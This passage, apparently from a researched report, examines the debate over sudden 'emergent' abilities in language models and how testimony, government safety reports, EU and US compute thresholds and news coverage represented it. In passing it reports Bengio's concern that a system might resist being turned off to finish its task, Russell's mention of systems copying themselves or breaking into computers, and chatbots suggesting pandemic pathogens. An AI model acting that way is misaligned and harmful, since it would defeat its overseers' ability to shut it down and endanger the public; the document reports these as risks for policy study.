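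Bengio also argued from fast, steady progress. He wrote that if human-level AI arrived within five years, scientists, regulators and international organizations would probably have far too little time to reduce the dangers. He proposed requiring developers to register any advanced AI trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Like the similar rule in "Frontier AI Regulation", this one relies on progress being regular.

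His written testimony does use the word "emergent", in a proposal for strict rules or bans on highly advanced AI systems "known for the risk of emergent goals". He gave the example of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. The fear is that a system will develop a goal its makers never gave it. For example, it might resist being turned off because that would prevent it from finishing its task. Such a goal could develop gradually, and rescoring a model's answers to arithmetic problems can't show whether the model has one.

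### Russell's doubts about scale

The third witness, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, was as worried as the other two but less impressed by language models. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, told senators that researchers disagreed about how intelligent the models were. A team at Microsoft had spent several months testing GPT-4 and reported "sparks of artificial general intelligence", while other researchers dismissed language models as "stochastic parrots". Russell compared the models to a page torn from a book, which displays intelligent words even though nobody thinks the paper is intelligent. He thought language models did more than display words, but nobody knew how much more.

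He even used arithmetic, the standard example of an emergent ability, as evidence of weakness. Language models had seen millions of addition problems and hundreds of explanations of how to add, he said, but still could not add numbers with many digits correctly. His claim is consistent with the graphs of 2022, because a model that looked like a sudden success on short problems could still fail on long ones. If the largest GPT-3 had kept its reliability of about 93 percent per digit on longer numbers, it would have got fewer than half of the sums with ten-digit answers right.

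Russell doubted that more data and computing power alone would lead to AI as capable as people in every important respect. He thought that it would take several new ideas, including better ways for AI systems to plan over long periods, and that nobody could say when researchers would find them. To show how quickly an idea can arrive, he told how Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, said in a speech in September 1933 that anyone who hoped to get power from atoms was "talking moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard read about the speech, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

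This argument is about a sudden change in what scientists know, not in a model's score as the model grows, so the critique doesn't apply to it. But physicists needed nine more years to build the first working reactor, so a sudden idea can still leave time to prepare. Russell's advice was to "prepare now and then find we have plenty of time to spare". Andrew Ng later treated expecting plenty of time as a reason to worry less.

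Russell also argued from unforeseen abilities. He testified that new kinds of risk were appearing almost every week as models gained new abilities, and cited an experiment in which chatbots suggested four possible pandemic pathogens to students at MIT within an hour. The experiment showed that the companies' safety training had failed to prevent such answers, but not that the students could have made any of the pathogens.

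His proposed remedy would apply whether abilities arrived abruptly or gradually. Companies would have to show that a system met basic safety requirements before selling it, and withdraw it if it broke the rules, for example by copying itself or breaking into other computers. But he conceded that nobody yet knew how to write a rule that would stop only the AI systems that threaten humanity's existence, or how to describe the earlier systems that might be developed into them. A regulator would therefore have trouble deciding which early signs to watch for, even if progress was smooth.

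### The House Science Committee's letter

Amodei had recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, oversee AI testing. After President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, NIST began setting up an AI Safety Institute. On 14 December, six members of the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about the new institute.

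*Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research Funding* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, lists the signers as Democrats Foushee, Zoe Lofgren and Haley Stevens and Republicans Frank Lucas, Mike Collins and Jay Obernolte. They wanted to know how the institute would award research money and who would oversee it, Nextgov reported in *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023).

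The immediate cause was NIST's planned research partnership with the RAND Corporation. The news article *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* says RAND has ties to technology billionaires, the AI industry and effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and takes AI risk very seriously. The lawmakers objected that NIST had not announced a competition for the grants. They also complained about the quality of AI safety research by outside groups, which they accused of hiding "behind secrecy". DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) adds that RAND played an important advisory role in shaping Biden's order.

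RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had already testified at a House Science Committee hearing in June 2023. In his Senate testimony, Amodei mentioned that Matheny had raised similar concerns in March.

To illustrate the poor state of the research, the lawmakers wrote that a finding of "emergent capabilities" and "sparks" of general intelligence had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". Their footnotes cite two papers. For the finding, they cite *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, the Microsoft paper by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues that Russell had mentioned in July. For the debunking, they cite Schaeffer and colleagues. But the two papers are about different things, and the paper that Schaeffer and colleagues mainly criticized is missing from the pair:

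| Paper | Models | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues (2022) | Several series of language models, each in a range of sizes | Some abilities are absent in small models and appear suddenly in large ones |
| Bubeck and colleagues (2023) | An early version of GPT-4 | This model shows the first signs of general intelligence |
| Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) | GPT-3 in four sizes, published results for other language models, and some image models | The way researchers score models can make steady progress look sudden |

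Bubeck and colleagues gave GPT-4 unfamiliar problems in fields such as mathematics, programming and law, and were impressed by the range of its abilities. They didn't rely on a graph of scores against model size. Schaeffer and colleagues explained why such a graph might bend sharply, but they didn't test GPT-4. Any general intelligence GPT-4 had could have developed gradually or suddenly, so showing that progress had been smooth wouldn't refute Bubeck and colleagues.

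The lawmakers could have made a much better criticism of the "Sparks" paper by using a point Marcus made in May. He told the Senate that scientists need to know what a model has memorized before they can tell whether it is doing anything new, and nobody outside OpenAI knew what text GPT-4 had learned from. Russell had likewise warned that an answer that looks original may be a blend of existing ones. This objection would have fitted the lawmakers' complaint about secrecy. But it would not have debunked the paper's claim, because it leaves open whether GPT-4 is intelligent.

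Schaeffer and colleagues concluded only that some of the claimed abilities appeared to be mirages, so "debunked" would have been too strong even if the footnote had cited Wei and colleagues.

The example also had little to do with the grant. Microsoft researchers, not RAND, wrote the "Sparks" paper, so its faults were no reason to distrust RAND's work. The demand for an open competition was reasonable with or without the example. The mistake mattered more because it could mislead other officials about AI risk. A reader of the letter could easily have thought that statisticians had refuted the warnings Congress heard that summer, although Amodei, Bengio and Russell had not relied on the disputed graphs.

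A NIST spokesperson said that the agency was considering a competitive process for funding research connected with the institute and had not made any decisions, according to the news article. The spokesperson did not say whether officials had told committee staff about the RAND plan at a briefing on 2 November.

Other groups soon cited the letter for their own purposes. In February 2024, Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, cited it in *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* when telling NIST that AI safety methods and claims about AI were "contested and lack scientific validity". The institute wanted NIST to develop sounder methods that would also protect people's rights. The goal was sensible, but the letter's best-known example was poor evidence for it.

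### CSET's correction

In April 2024, CSET published an explainer on emergent abilities, partly to clear up confusion among policymakers. CSET's executive director, Dewey Murdick, had testified beside Matheny at the House committee's June hearing. The explainer described the committee's remark as a claim that the mirage critique had debunked Wei and colleagues. That reading was understandable, since the critique mainly addressed their paper, but the footnote in the committee's letter cites Bubeck and colleagues. The explainer corrected the word "debunked" but did not mention that the lawmakers had cited the wrong paper.

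CSET's account of the science was still much better than the committee's. It told policymakers that Wei and colleagues had themselves warned about all-or-nothing scoring, and that researchers had devised the smoother metrics only after seeing the jumps. But it gave the critique too much credit in one place, where it said that researchers could use a smooth metric to "directly predict" the sudden changes. Schaeffer and colleagues had only explained jumps that other researchers had already reported.

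CSET also rejected the more mysterious versions of the 2022 claim. It called unexpected developments in language models "neither magical nor inexplicable" and said that developers have a limited ability to predict them. This is more modest than Murphy's claim about chemistry, but it is enough to support the argument from unforeseen abilities.

The explainer offered some evidence that prediction might improve. Forecasters in the 2021 contest had badly underestimated AI's test scores, but when Steinhardt ran another contest in 2022, the forecasts for the following year were much more accurate. This was only one year's improvement, however, and CSET warned that predicting what a model will do in the real world may be even harder than predicting its test scores. It recommended significantly more research on prediction and measurement, much as Amodei had when he asked the Senate to fund NIST.

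## How did government risk reports and laws handle the dispute?

Officials who wrote about AI risk for governments were more careful than the House Science Committee had been. In October 2023 the UK government acknowledged that researchers disagreed about sudden jumps in ability, but argued that nobody could reliably predict new abilities anyway. An international panel led by Yoshua Bengio took a similar position in 2024, but by 2026 its members treated sudden jumps as fact. The main rules in the European Union and the United States used computing power to identify models that might be dangerous, which works better if abilities improve smoothly.

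### The UK paper and "In any case"

Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government prepared for it with *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper published the month before. The paper called for more research into AI risk and did not represent government policy. Eight experts commented on the paper, including Bengio; Paul Christiano, who expected AI progress to be fast but continuous; and Arvind Narayanan, who co-writes the skeptical newsletter AI Snake Oil.

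The officials covered the dispute over jumps in two sentences. In the first, they wrote that some models had shown no sign of improvement "before a certain scale and then rapidly improved suddenly", but that the interpretation of these examples was "contested". They cited Wei and colleagues for the jumps in footnote 84 and the mirage critique in footnote 85. They began the second sentence with "In any case" and wrote that "we cannot currently reliably predict ahead of time" which new abilities a model will gain from more computing power and data.

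With the words "In any case", the argument shifts from sudden jumps to unforeseen abilities. A reader who agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues can ignore the first sentence and still accept the second, because a gradual rise can surprise people too. The shift is fair, but the officials gave footnotes for both sides of the dispute and none for the claim their argument rested on. They also did not mention that the two questions are connected. If researchers could find a smooth metric before an ability arrived, they might be able to predict the ability, so the critique has some bearing on the second sentence too.

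The officials reprinted a graph from Wei and colleagues next to this passage, with a caption saying that abilities "may appear suddenly or unexpectedly" as computing power increases. A graph can show that a score rose steeply, but not whether anyone expected the rise. A reader who looked only at the figures would have seen the evidence for jumps but none of the critique.

The paper also cites a second skeptical study of emergence, "Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?" In-context learning is the skill of picking up a task from the instructions and examples in a prompt. The officials used the study in a different section, as evidence that models often solve hard problems with overly simple methods, and didn't mention that it was relevant to the dispute over jumps.

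Most of the paper's case for concern does not depend on the graph. The officials wrote that users often find abilities that tests before release missed, and that better prompts or software tools can bring out more of them at little cost. They also described very fast progress, with the computing power used in training growing 55-million-fold in a decade, or about sixfold a year. GPT-3.5 scored below most people on calculus questions, and GPT-4, released months later, scored about as well as the median person. One footnote cites "Continuous doesn't mean slow", an article by Tom Davidson.

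Annex A describes current abilities in areas such as mathematics, memory and robotics. Annex B, on the security risks of generative AI, repeats the argument from unforeseen abilities by warning of technological surprise and unanticipated threats.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a long academic review published six months after the UK paper, cites Wei and colleagues and then the mirage critique. Like the UK paper, it then continues with "In any case". Like the post on Windows on Theory, it treats prediction as dependent on breaking an ability down into simpler skills that improve predictably, and it leaves open how to find those skills.

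### The Lords and the AI Index

In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published a report on large language models. Its members thought an AI catastrophe killing thousands of people in Britain was unlikely within three years. They were more concerned that no warning indicators existed for a rapid and uncontrollable rise in AI's abilities, and they asked the government's new AI Safety Institute to work on some. Such indicators would be useful whether abilities arrived abruptly or gradually.

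The 2024 edition of Stanford's *AI Index*, an annual survey of the field, featured the critique as a research highlight and presented it as a challenge to the belief that models will inevitably develop unpredictable new behaviors as they grow. That overstates the critique, which did not show that anyone could predict what a larger model would do. The *AI Index* comes from HAI, the Stanford institute that had publicized the critique in 2023, so its favorable summary wasn't an independent assessment.

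### The International AI Safety Report

The countries that met at Bletchley agreed to support a joint scientific report on AI safety, and Bengio chaired the panel that wrote it. The first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, came out in May 2024. Its 75 contributors included experts nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations.

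The panel discussed the dispute at greater length than the UK officials had. It reported "many documented examples" of abilities that appear at a certain scale, "sometimes suddenly", and warned that harmful abilities might emerge unexpectedly. It said researchers were still debating whether such abilities "appear gradually or suddenly", and explained how a more continuous metric can make the rise look smoother. Unlike the UK officials, the panel connected this point about metrics to prediction, saying that abilities that now seem sudden "may turn out to be predictable further in advance" if researchers measure progress differently. It left open whether this would work for new models.

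This is the best short account of the dispute in any of the government reports, but it leaves out the main reply to the critique, Du and colleagues' finding that some thresholds remain under smooth metrics. The panel cited their paper only as a source of examples.

The interim report describes another difficulty for forecasters, inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse on some tasks. For example, when asked to finish a well-known phrase with a new ending, larger models are more likely to repeat the familiar one. Some of these declines reverse as models grow further. A forecaster who extrapolated from the early decline would then get the direction wrong, even if performance changed gradually throughout.

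### How the wording changed

The full *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025 by Bengio, Sören Mindermann, Daniel Privitera and colleagues, covered the dispute more briefly than the interim version. The interim version had said that the emergence of new abilities "may be hard to predict", and the full report called it "often hard to predict". The full report also dropped the explanation of metrics. It cited the mirage critique as one of two references for the statement that researchers had "made some progress in predicting 'emergent' capabilities".

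That description makes the same mistake as CSET's explainer from the year before. A reader of the January edition would not learn what Schaeffer and colleagues had argued, or that their argument cast doubt on some of the examples in the same paragraph.

The panel noted that definitions of "emergent" differ over whether an ability must appear suddenly. In its list of key terms, it defined "emergent behaviour" more loosely, as anything an AI system does that its developers or users did not program or intend. By that definition, unintended behavior could be emergent even if a small model had always shown it.

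Two other passages in the January edition are more relevant to the question of warning than the one on emergence. In one, the panel considered sudden progress caused by better algorithms rather than larger models. It judged that large, broad improvements of this kind are "rare but cannot be ruled out", and called the evidence very limited.

The other passage concerns long tasks. The panel cited two studies in which, as problems got longer, errors increased faster than a constant error rate per step would imply. A forecaster who applied the critique's formula would therefore have overestimated what the models in those studies could do on long tasks.

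In October 2025 the panel issued *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update*, which attributed recent gains to new training techniques. Developers had trained models to reason step by step and let them use more computing power when answering. The best models could now solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. The 2022 claim was about the effects of making models bigger, so it mostly did not apply to these gains.

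The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, makes firmer claims about jumps in capability than either earlier edition. "Specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even as overall performance improves steadily," the panel wrote, and it described "sudden jumps" that make planning difficult. In 2024 the panel had described a debate over whether the leaps were sudden at all. In 2026 it wrote that researchers disagree about "how unpredictable these capability leaps truly are", and cited the mirage critique as one of four references.

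The example also changed. In the two earlier editions, models gained the ability to add large numbers "at a certain scale" if prompted to work step by step. In the 2026 edition, the jump comes "once they were prompted to work step-by-step", and the panel contrasts this with gradual improvement from scale. Only the earlier version fits Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence. The new version instead supports the argument from hidden abilities, because a better prompt brings out an ability that a trained model already had.

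| Publication | On whether abilities jump | How it uses the mirage critique |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, October 2023 | Examples exist, but their interpretation is "contested" | As a sign of disagreement |
| Interim Report, May 2024 | Researchers debate whether abilities appear "gradually or suddenly" | Explains the argument about metrics |
| International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | Abilities appear "sometimes suddenly" | As progress in prediction |
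| International AI Safety Report 2026, February 2026 | "Sudden jumps" happen | As a sign of disagreement about how predictable the jumps are |

Research since 2023 justifies some of this added confidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of efforts to explain how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples, and inside models during a single training run. But the review calls it an open question which changes in behavior reflect a real change in the model's mechanisms. The panel's wording would have been better supported if it had cited such results for the word "sudden" and kept its 2024 explanation of the metrics.

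The 2026 edition also gives policymakers a reason to worry that does not depend on sudden jumps in ability. For six years, the length of software tasks that AI could finish with an 80 percent success rate had doubled about every seven months, reaching tasks that take a human expert 30 minutes. The panel calculated that, if this continued, by the end of the decade AI would be completing projects that take days. By December 2026, models were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

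### Why the EU chose computing power

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" extra duties to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOPs.

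This threshold is close to the compute used in the largest training runs of 2023. According to the Interim Report, Inflection-2, the largest model that year with a published figure, used 10²⁵ FLOPs. The Act likewise defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. No one had seen an ability jump at 10²⁵ FLOPs, and GPT-3's arithmetic scores began to rise at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, 500 times lower.

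Lawmakers gave a practical reason for counting computation. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of part of the Act's preamble, notes that training "takes considerable planning", including allocating computing power in advance. A developer therefore knows before training ends whether a model will exceed the computation threshold, and must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of knowing. A rule could not require such early notice of an ability that developers discover only by testing the finished model.

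The lawmakers also wrote in *Recital 111*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, that people may understand a model's full range of abilities better after it reaches the market.

The Commission can also classify a model below the computing threshold as posing systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, points out that only one of the Commission's criteria concerns computing power. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should classify ESM3, a model that works with proteins, in this way. ESM3 took only about 10²⁴ FLOPs to train, a tenth of the threshold, but the paper argues that it could help with some stages of making a biological weapon. The argument depends on what the model can do, regardless of how suddenly it gained those abilities.

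The code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, works in a similar way. Under the final version, published in July 2025, companies are expected to run lighter tests at set points during a model's development and to estimate when their models will reach more dangerous levels of ability. The tests would help catch an abrupt change, while the estimates depend on progress being at least partly regular.

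### The US order and its end

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs, the same figure as in "Frontier AI Regulation". Companies training models above this threshold had to notify the government and share their safety test results. The order also covered data centers capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Caputo (2025) notes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the Secretary of Commerce was supposed to replace these figures with better ones.

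President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The revocation resulted from the change of president rather than any finding about metrics. Many of the rules that agencies had already issued under the order stayed in force until the agencies could withdraw them.

### Does any of these rules need jumps to be real?

None of them does, and sudden jumps would make the thresholds less useful. If a dangerous ability appeared abruptly at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, a model just past that point would have the full ability but still fall below the EU's threshold. If the ability instead grew steadily between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOPs, the rule would still miss some danger, but the models regulators watched would be more dangerous than the ones they didn't.

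Caputo argues that regulators can use the size of a training run to estimate what kind of advance to expect, because scaling laws roughly predict how capable a model will be. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right that abilities usually improve smoothly, that strengthens the case for laws based on training size.

The argument from unforeseen abilities gives the thresholds some support. If regulators could forecast which model would first be able to help design a weapon, they could regulate that model directly and leave other large ones alone. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes limits that would trigger a pause in development, calls computing power an indirect proxy for risk but favors it because it can be measured and lets governments step in before "potentially uncontrollable capabilities emerge". Someone who believes in sudden jumps will find the case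 for stepping in early especially persuasive, but it applies equally to an ability that grows over several months without anyone testing for it.

The serious objections to the thresholds have little to do with the mirage critique. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the thresholds: that someone can reliably measure or report the computation, that a threshold separates riskier models from safer ones, and that it will stay useful as the technology changes. Regulators still rely on companies' own figures for how much computation they used.

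The third assumption is already doubtful. The International AI Safety Report estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year, which leaves one twenty-seventh after three years. Matching a model that took 10²⁵ FLOPs to train in 2023 would then take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026, far below the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing, so the threshold also covers models that are no longer near the frontier. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with such changes.

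Caputo's main worry was that companies were running out of good training text and would turn from larger training runs to models that reason for longer before answering. He was too quick to suggest that larger training runs were reaching their limits, since OpenAI's figures show loss falling faster in 2026 than before. But he was right that regulators were overlooking longer reasoning. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* reviewed the existing thresholds and found that all of them count the computation used in training and none creates a duty based on the computation a model uses to answer. The jump in skill at addition that Bengio's panel described in 2026 came from asking a model to work step by step. A developer could produce a similar jump in a more dangerous skill without getting any closer to the legal threshold.

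## What did news coverage tell the public?

In March and April 2023, *Quanta Magazine*, a US senator and the television program *60 Minutes* told the public about AI systems with surprising new skills. Quanta kept most of the researchers' caveats, but the senator and the program described machines that decided what to learn or picked up a language without training. Universities were no more careful when they publicized the skeptical research. Stanford's announcement of the mirage critique included conclusions that weren't in the paper. In August 2024, the University of Bath announced that language models pose no existential threat, based on a study of how they follow instructions. Nobody seems to have published a count of the stories on each side, so it's hard to say which claims reached more people.

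### Quanta's "unpredictable abilities"

Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* came out on 16 March 2023, the same week as GPT-4. It opens with a BIG-bench task in which models had to name a film from a row of emojis. One of the simplest models kept repeating that the movie was about a man. Medium-sized models guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex one correctly answered *Finding Nemo*.

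The magazine told readers that large models can produce "hundreds" of emergent abilities, although Jason Wei's list had 137. Further down, the article reported that researchers had found sudden jumps on about 5 percent of BIG-bench's tasks, or roughly ten of the 204, which makes them look much rarer. On many other tasks performance rose steadily, and on some it didn't improve with model size at all.

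The emoji result depended partly on how researchers asked the question. When Google's Ethan Dyer and his colleagues gave the models a list of films to choose from, accuracy rose more gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues later attributed many jumps to multiple-choice scoring, but here it made the rise more gradual because it replaced an even stricter test, in which a model had to write the title unaided and got no credit for a near miss. A model choosing from a list can succeed with only a vague association with fish. Quanta readers who read past the opening could therefore have learned about the measurement problem six weeks before the mirage critique appeared.

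The article also gives an example of a harmful change. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic said that on BBQ, a test of social bias, "larger models abruptly become more biased." But the model became less biased when researchers instructed it not to rely on stereotypes. The example is a better precedent for a dangerous jump than three-digit addition, which shows no harm, though Ganguli didn't say whether the rise in bias would still look abrupt under another metric.

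Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, gave Quanta two possible explanations for emergence. Larger models might learn something fundamentally new, or they might just learn statistical rules of thumb that smaller models can't. Pavlick said nobody could tell which was happening without a better understanding of how the models work. Quanta added little to the researchers' claims apart from rounding up the number of abilities.

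### Senator Murphy's chemistry post

On 26 March, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut posted on Twitter that ChatGPT had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry". He wrote that nobody had programmed it to learn chemistry and that "it decided to teach itself", and he concluded, "Something is coming. We aren't ready." Gizmodo (2023) reprinted the full post.

A source close to the matter told The Daily Beast, for its article *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren’t Ready for the AI Boom*, that Murphy got the idea from a presentation by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. In that presentation, "The A.I. Dilemma", Harris and Raskin said that models "have suddenly taught themselves research grade chemistry". They also claimed that ChatGPT was better at it than many systems trained specifically for chemistry research. Murphy left out this comparison, which people could at least have checked, and added that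 ChatGPT had made a decision.

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, replied to Murphy that "every sentence is incorrect." She explained in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* (Mitchell, 2023) that nothing inside the chatbot decides to do anything, and that its training data included plenty of text about chemistry.

Those are the two most important corrections, but "every sentence" goes too far. OpenAI's programmers hadn't written rules for doing chemistry, and a new model's abilities often surprise its makers. CSET later described a model's specific abilities as "discovered, not designed". Other corrections were cruder than Mitchell's. Vice quoted a note that Twitter attached to the post. The note called ChatGPT "a system of averages", which isn't an accurate description of a language model either.

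Mitchell was also surprised by what the models could do. In Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It*, she said of their ability to do tasks they weren't directly trained for, "I don't know how they're doing it". She added that the models had "challenged my views". She could reject Murphy's account of how ChatGPT learned chemistry without thinking its abilities were predictable.

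Murphy answered that he had been "using shorthand" and was not talking about AI going rogue. He accused his critics of trying to "bully policymakers away from regulating new technology". Mitchell found this ironic, since many of the critics, including her, wanted more transparency and accountability from AI companies.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser on AI policy, told VentureBeat that an organized campaign was spreading fear of sentient AI. He couldn't say who was behind it, and he thought Murphy's concern was genuine. He argued for giving priority to the existing problems with automated decisions, and said Black taxpayers were being audited at three times the rate of white taxpayers.

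Murphy's post supports, at most, the argument from unforeseen abilities. It doesn't compare ChatGPT with any smaller model, so it provides no evidence of a sudden jump, and the mirage critique neither confirms nor refutes the post.

### "60 Minutes" and the Bengali example

Three weeks later, on 16 April, *60 Minutes* broadcast a report about AI at Google. The correspondent Scott Pelley called emergent properties the "most mysterious" of the issues with AI (CBS News transcript, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*). He told viewers that "some AI systems are teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". His example was a Google program that "adapted, on its own" to questions in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know".

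In fact, Google had trained the program, PaLM, on Bengali. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team and is not related to Melanie, pointed to Google's own paper about the model. According to BuzzFeed News, the paper put Bengali at 0.026 percent of the training data. The Daily Beast gave the amount as roughly 194 million tokens. Fox News reported only 0.006 percent, but Google trained PaLM on about 780 billion tokens, so the token count fits BuzzFeed's figure much better.

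Even if each Bengali word took up four tokens, that small share of PaLM's training data would have contained nearly 50 million words, about as many as 500 novels.

Google's spokesperson, Jason Post, told BuzzFeed News that the company had never said otherwise. PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but Google had not trained it to translate or answer questions. Post said the model "learned these emergent capabilities on its own". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had made a similar claim in 2022, when he said PaLM had never seen matching sentences in Bengali and English.

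This is a much better claim than Pelley's. A model that learns two languages separately and can then translate between them has combined its skills in a way its developers didn't directly teach, which fits the older sense of emergence. But *60 Minutes* showed only one model, and seeing a jump between model sizes requires comparing models of different sizes.

James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, made a different overstatement in the broadcast when he said that after very little prompting, the program "can now translate all of Bengali". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how Google had tested it, which neither Manyika nor Pelley had explained to viewers.

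The rest of the broadcast made "teaching themselves" even harder to understand. Pelley showed small robots that had learned to play soccer. Their engineers had given them only the goal of scoring, and the program spent about two weeks trying out moves and keeping those that worked. The engineers intended the robots to learn soccer, though the tactics may have surprised them. Viewers heard much the same language about PaLM, which was trained to predict text and learned to translate as a by-product.

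Pichai was more careful than the narrator. He said some people think the programs just repeat what they have seen online, while others see emergent properties such as creativity, reasoning and planning. He recommended approaching the question with humility.

Other outlets repeated the Bengali claim, sometimes with the correction. The Business Standard's *Google AI teaches itself Bangla* included Margaret Mitchell's evidence that the headline was wrong. Asia News Network's *Google's AI apparently learned Bangla without any training* reported that Google's chatbot Bard had learned the language from a single sentence in English, although CBS had told The Daily Beast that the program wasn't Bard. Quartz also repeated the claim that the system had taught itself a language it wasn't trained to know.

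Bender's larger concern was that talk of mysterious emergent properties "makes it harder to create appropriate regulation", because it shifts responsibility from companies to their products. Anderljung and colleagues argued nearly the opposite that summer, citing unexpected abilities as a reason to regulate. The two positions can be compatible. Google chose to train PaLM on Bengali text, so it is responsible for the result even if it didn't foresee every use.

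In a conversation with Scientific American, the journalist George Musser gave a better explanation than any of these reports. He said that a model's response can always be traced back to its training data, and that the surprising part is the model's ability to "pull things together in unusual ways". This would have explained both Murphy's chemistry example and PaLM's Bengali.

### Stanford's rebuttal

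Schaeffer and colleagues released their paper on 28 April, twelve days after the broadcast. On 8 May, Stanford HAI published an article about it, quoting the pause letter's phrase about "emergent capabilities" and suggesting that "we can perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed". Schaeffer said he began to doubt the jumps in ability during a lecture about them, when he noticed that many appeared only under a few scoring methods.

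Several of the article's claims go beyond the paper or differ from it:

| Stanford HAI | Schaeffer and colleagues' paper |
|---|---|
| 25 of 29 metrics show no emergent abilities | Possible jumps under at most 5 of 39 preferred metrics |
| Those 25 metrics show "continuous, linear growth" | Smoother curves on the particular tasks that the researchers rescored |
| The mirage "only exists" because of the choice of metric | Some claimed abilities "appear to be mirages", and others may be real |
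| Nobody needs to worry about "accidentally stumbling onto" artificial general intelligence | No test of general intelligence |

The claim about linear growth is the least obvious mistake. A metric can show no jump because performance rises steadily or because it never rises, so counting the metrics without jumps doesn't show which happened. Quanta had reported that larger models did no better on some BIG-bench tasks.

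Schaeffer also told Stanford HAI that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts", and the article used a version of this as its subtitle. The phrase describes emergence in the older sense, in which a system has abilities that its parts lack. For example, GPT-3 can add, although no single artificial neuron can. Schaeffer and colleagues had disputed only whether such abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow.

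The article also mixed up emergent properties with Nate Soares's "sharp left turn".

The statement about general intelligence matters most for beliefs about risk. The Stanford researchers had tested only arithmetic, published benchmark scores and small image models, but a reader who trusted the statement would have concluded that they had ruled out one of the main ways AI could become dangerous. Schaeffer's quoted prediction that "we should be able to see it coming" was more cautious than the article's summary, but the paper didn't support that prediction either.

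Another early report, The Decoder's *AI's most puzzling aspect has just been challenged*, was more careful and said only that the abilities "may be more of a metric-induced mirage than a real phenomenon". In April 2024, Schaeffer's colleague Miranda told AIhub that even defining emergence was "a good and hard question to answer cleanly".

### Quanta's second article

In February 2024, Quanta Magazine published another article on the subject, *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* The headline used "unexpected" where the 2023 headline had used "unpredictable", and it was now phrased as a question. This introduced the dispute more fairly than Stanford HAI's flat statement that the abilities "are a mirage".

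Koyejo told the magazine that the transition to a new ability "is much more predictable than people give it credit for". Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, pointed out that the paper doesn't explain how to tell which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when. "So in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable," she said. Li was right, because the paper had not forecast any new model's scores. The magazine nevertheless wrote in the article's subtitle that the abilities develop "gradually and predictably, depending on how you measure them", though the study supported "gradually" much better than "predictably".

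Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, made a different objection. He praised the paper for breaking tasks into steps, but said that jumps still appear in the research literature even for one-step predictions and continuous metrics. Du and colleagues published evidence of this kind the following month. Tamkin's main concern was how to "not get surprised by the next generation of models."

Xia Hu of Rice University predicted that larger models would show real emergence even if current ones didn't, because they would "borrow knowledge from other tasks and other models". He gave the magazine no evidence for this. Still, people who read the whole article would have learned what the critique showed, who disagreed and why.

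### Is it all in-context learning?

*Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, by Sheng Lu and colleagues, also challenged the 2022 claim. Schaeffer and colleagues had asked whether abilities appear suddenly, but Lu and colleagues asked whether the models had gained new abilities at all or had only become better at using the instructions and examples in a prompt.

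Suppose a model fails a type of puzzle when given only the puzzle, but succeeds after seeing three solved examples. One explanation is that the model can reason about such puzzles. Lu and colleagues would instead attribute its success to in-context learning, meaning that it has learned to imitate the pattern in the examples.

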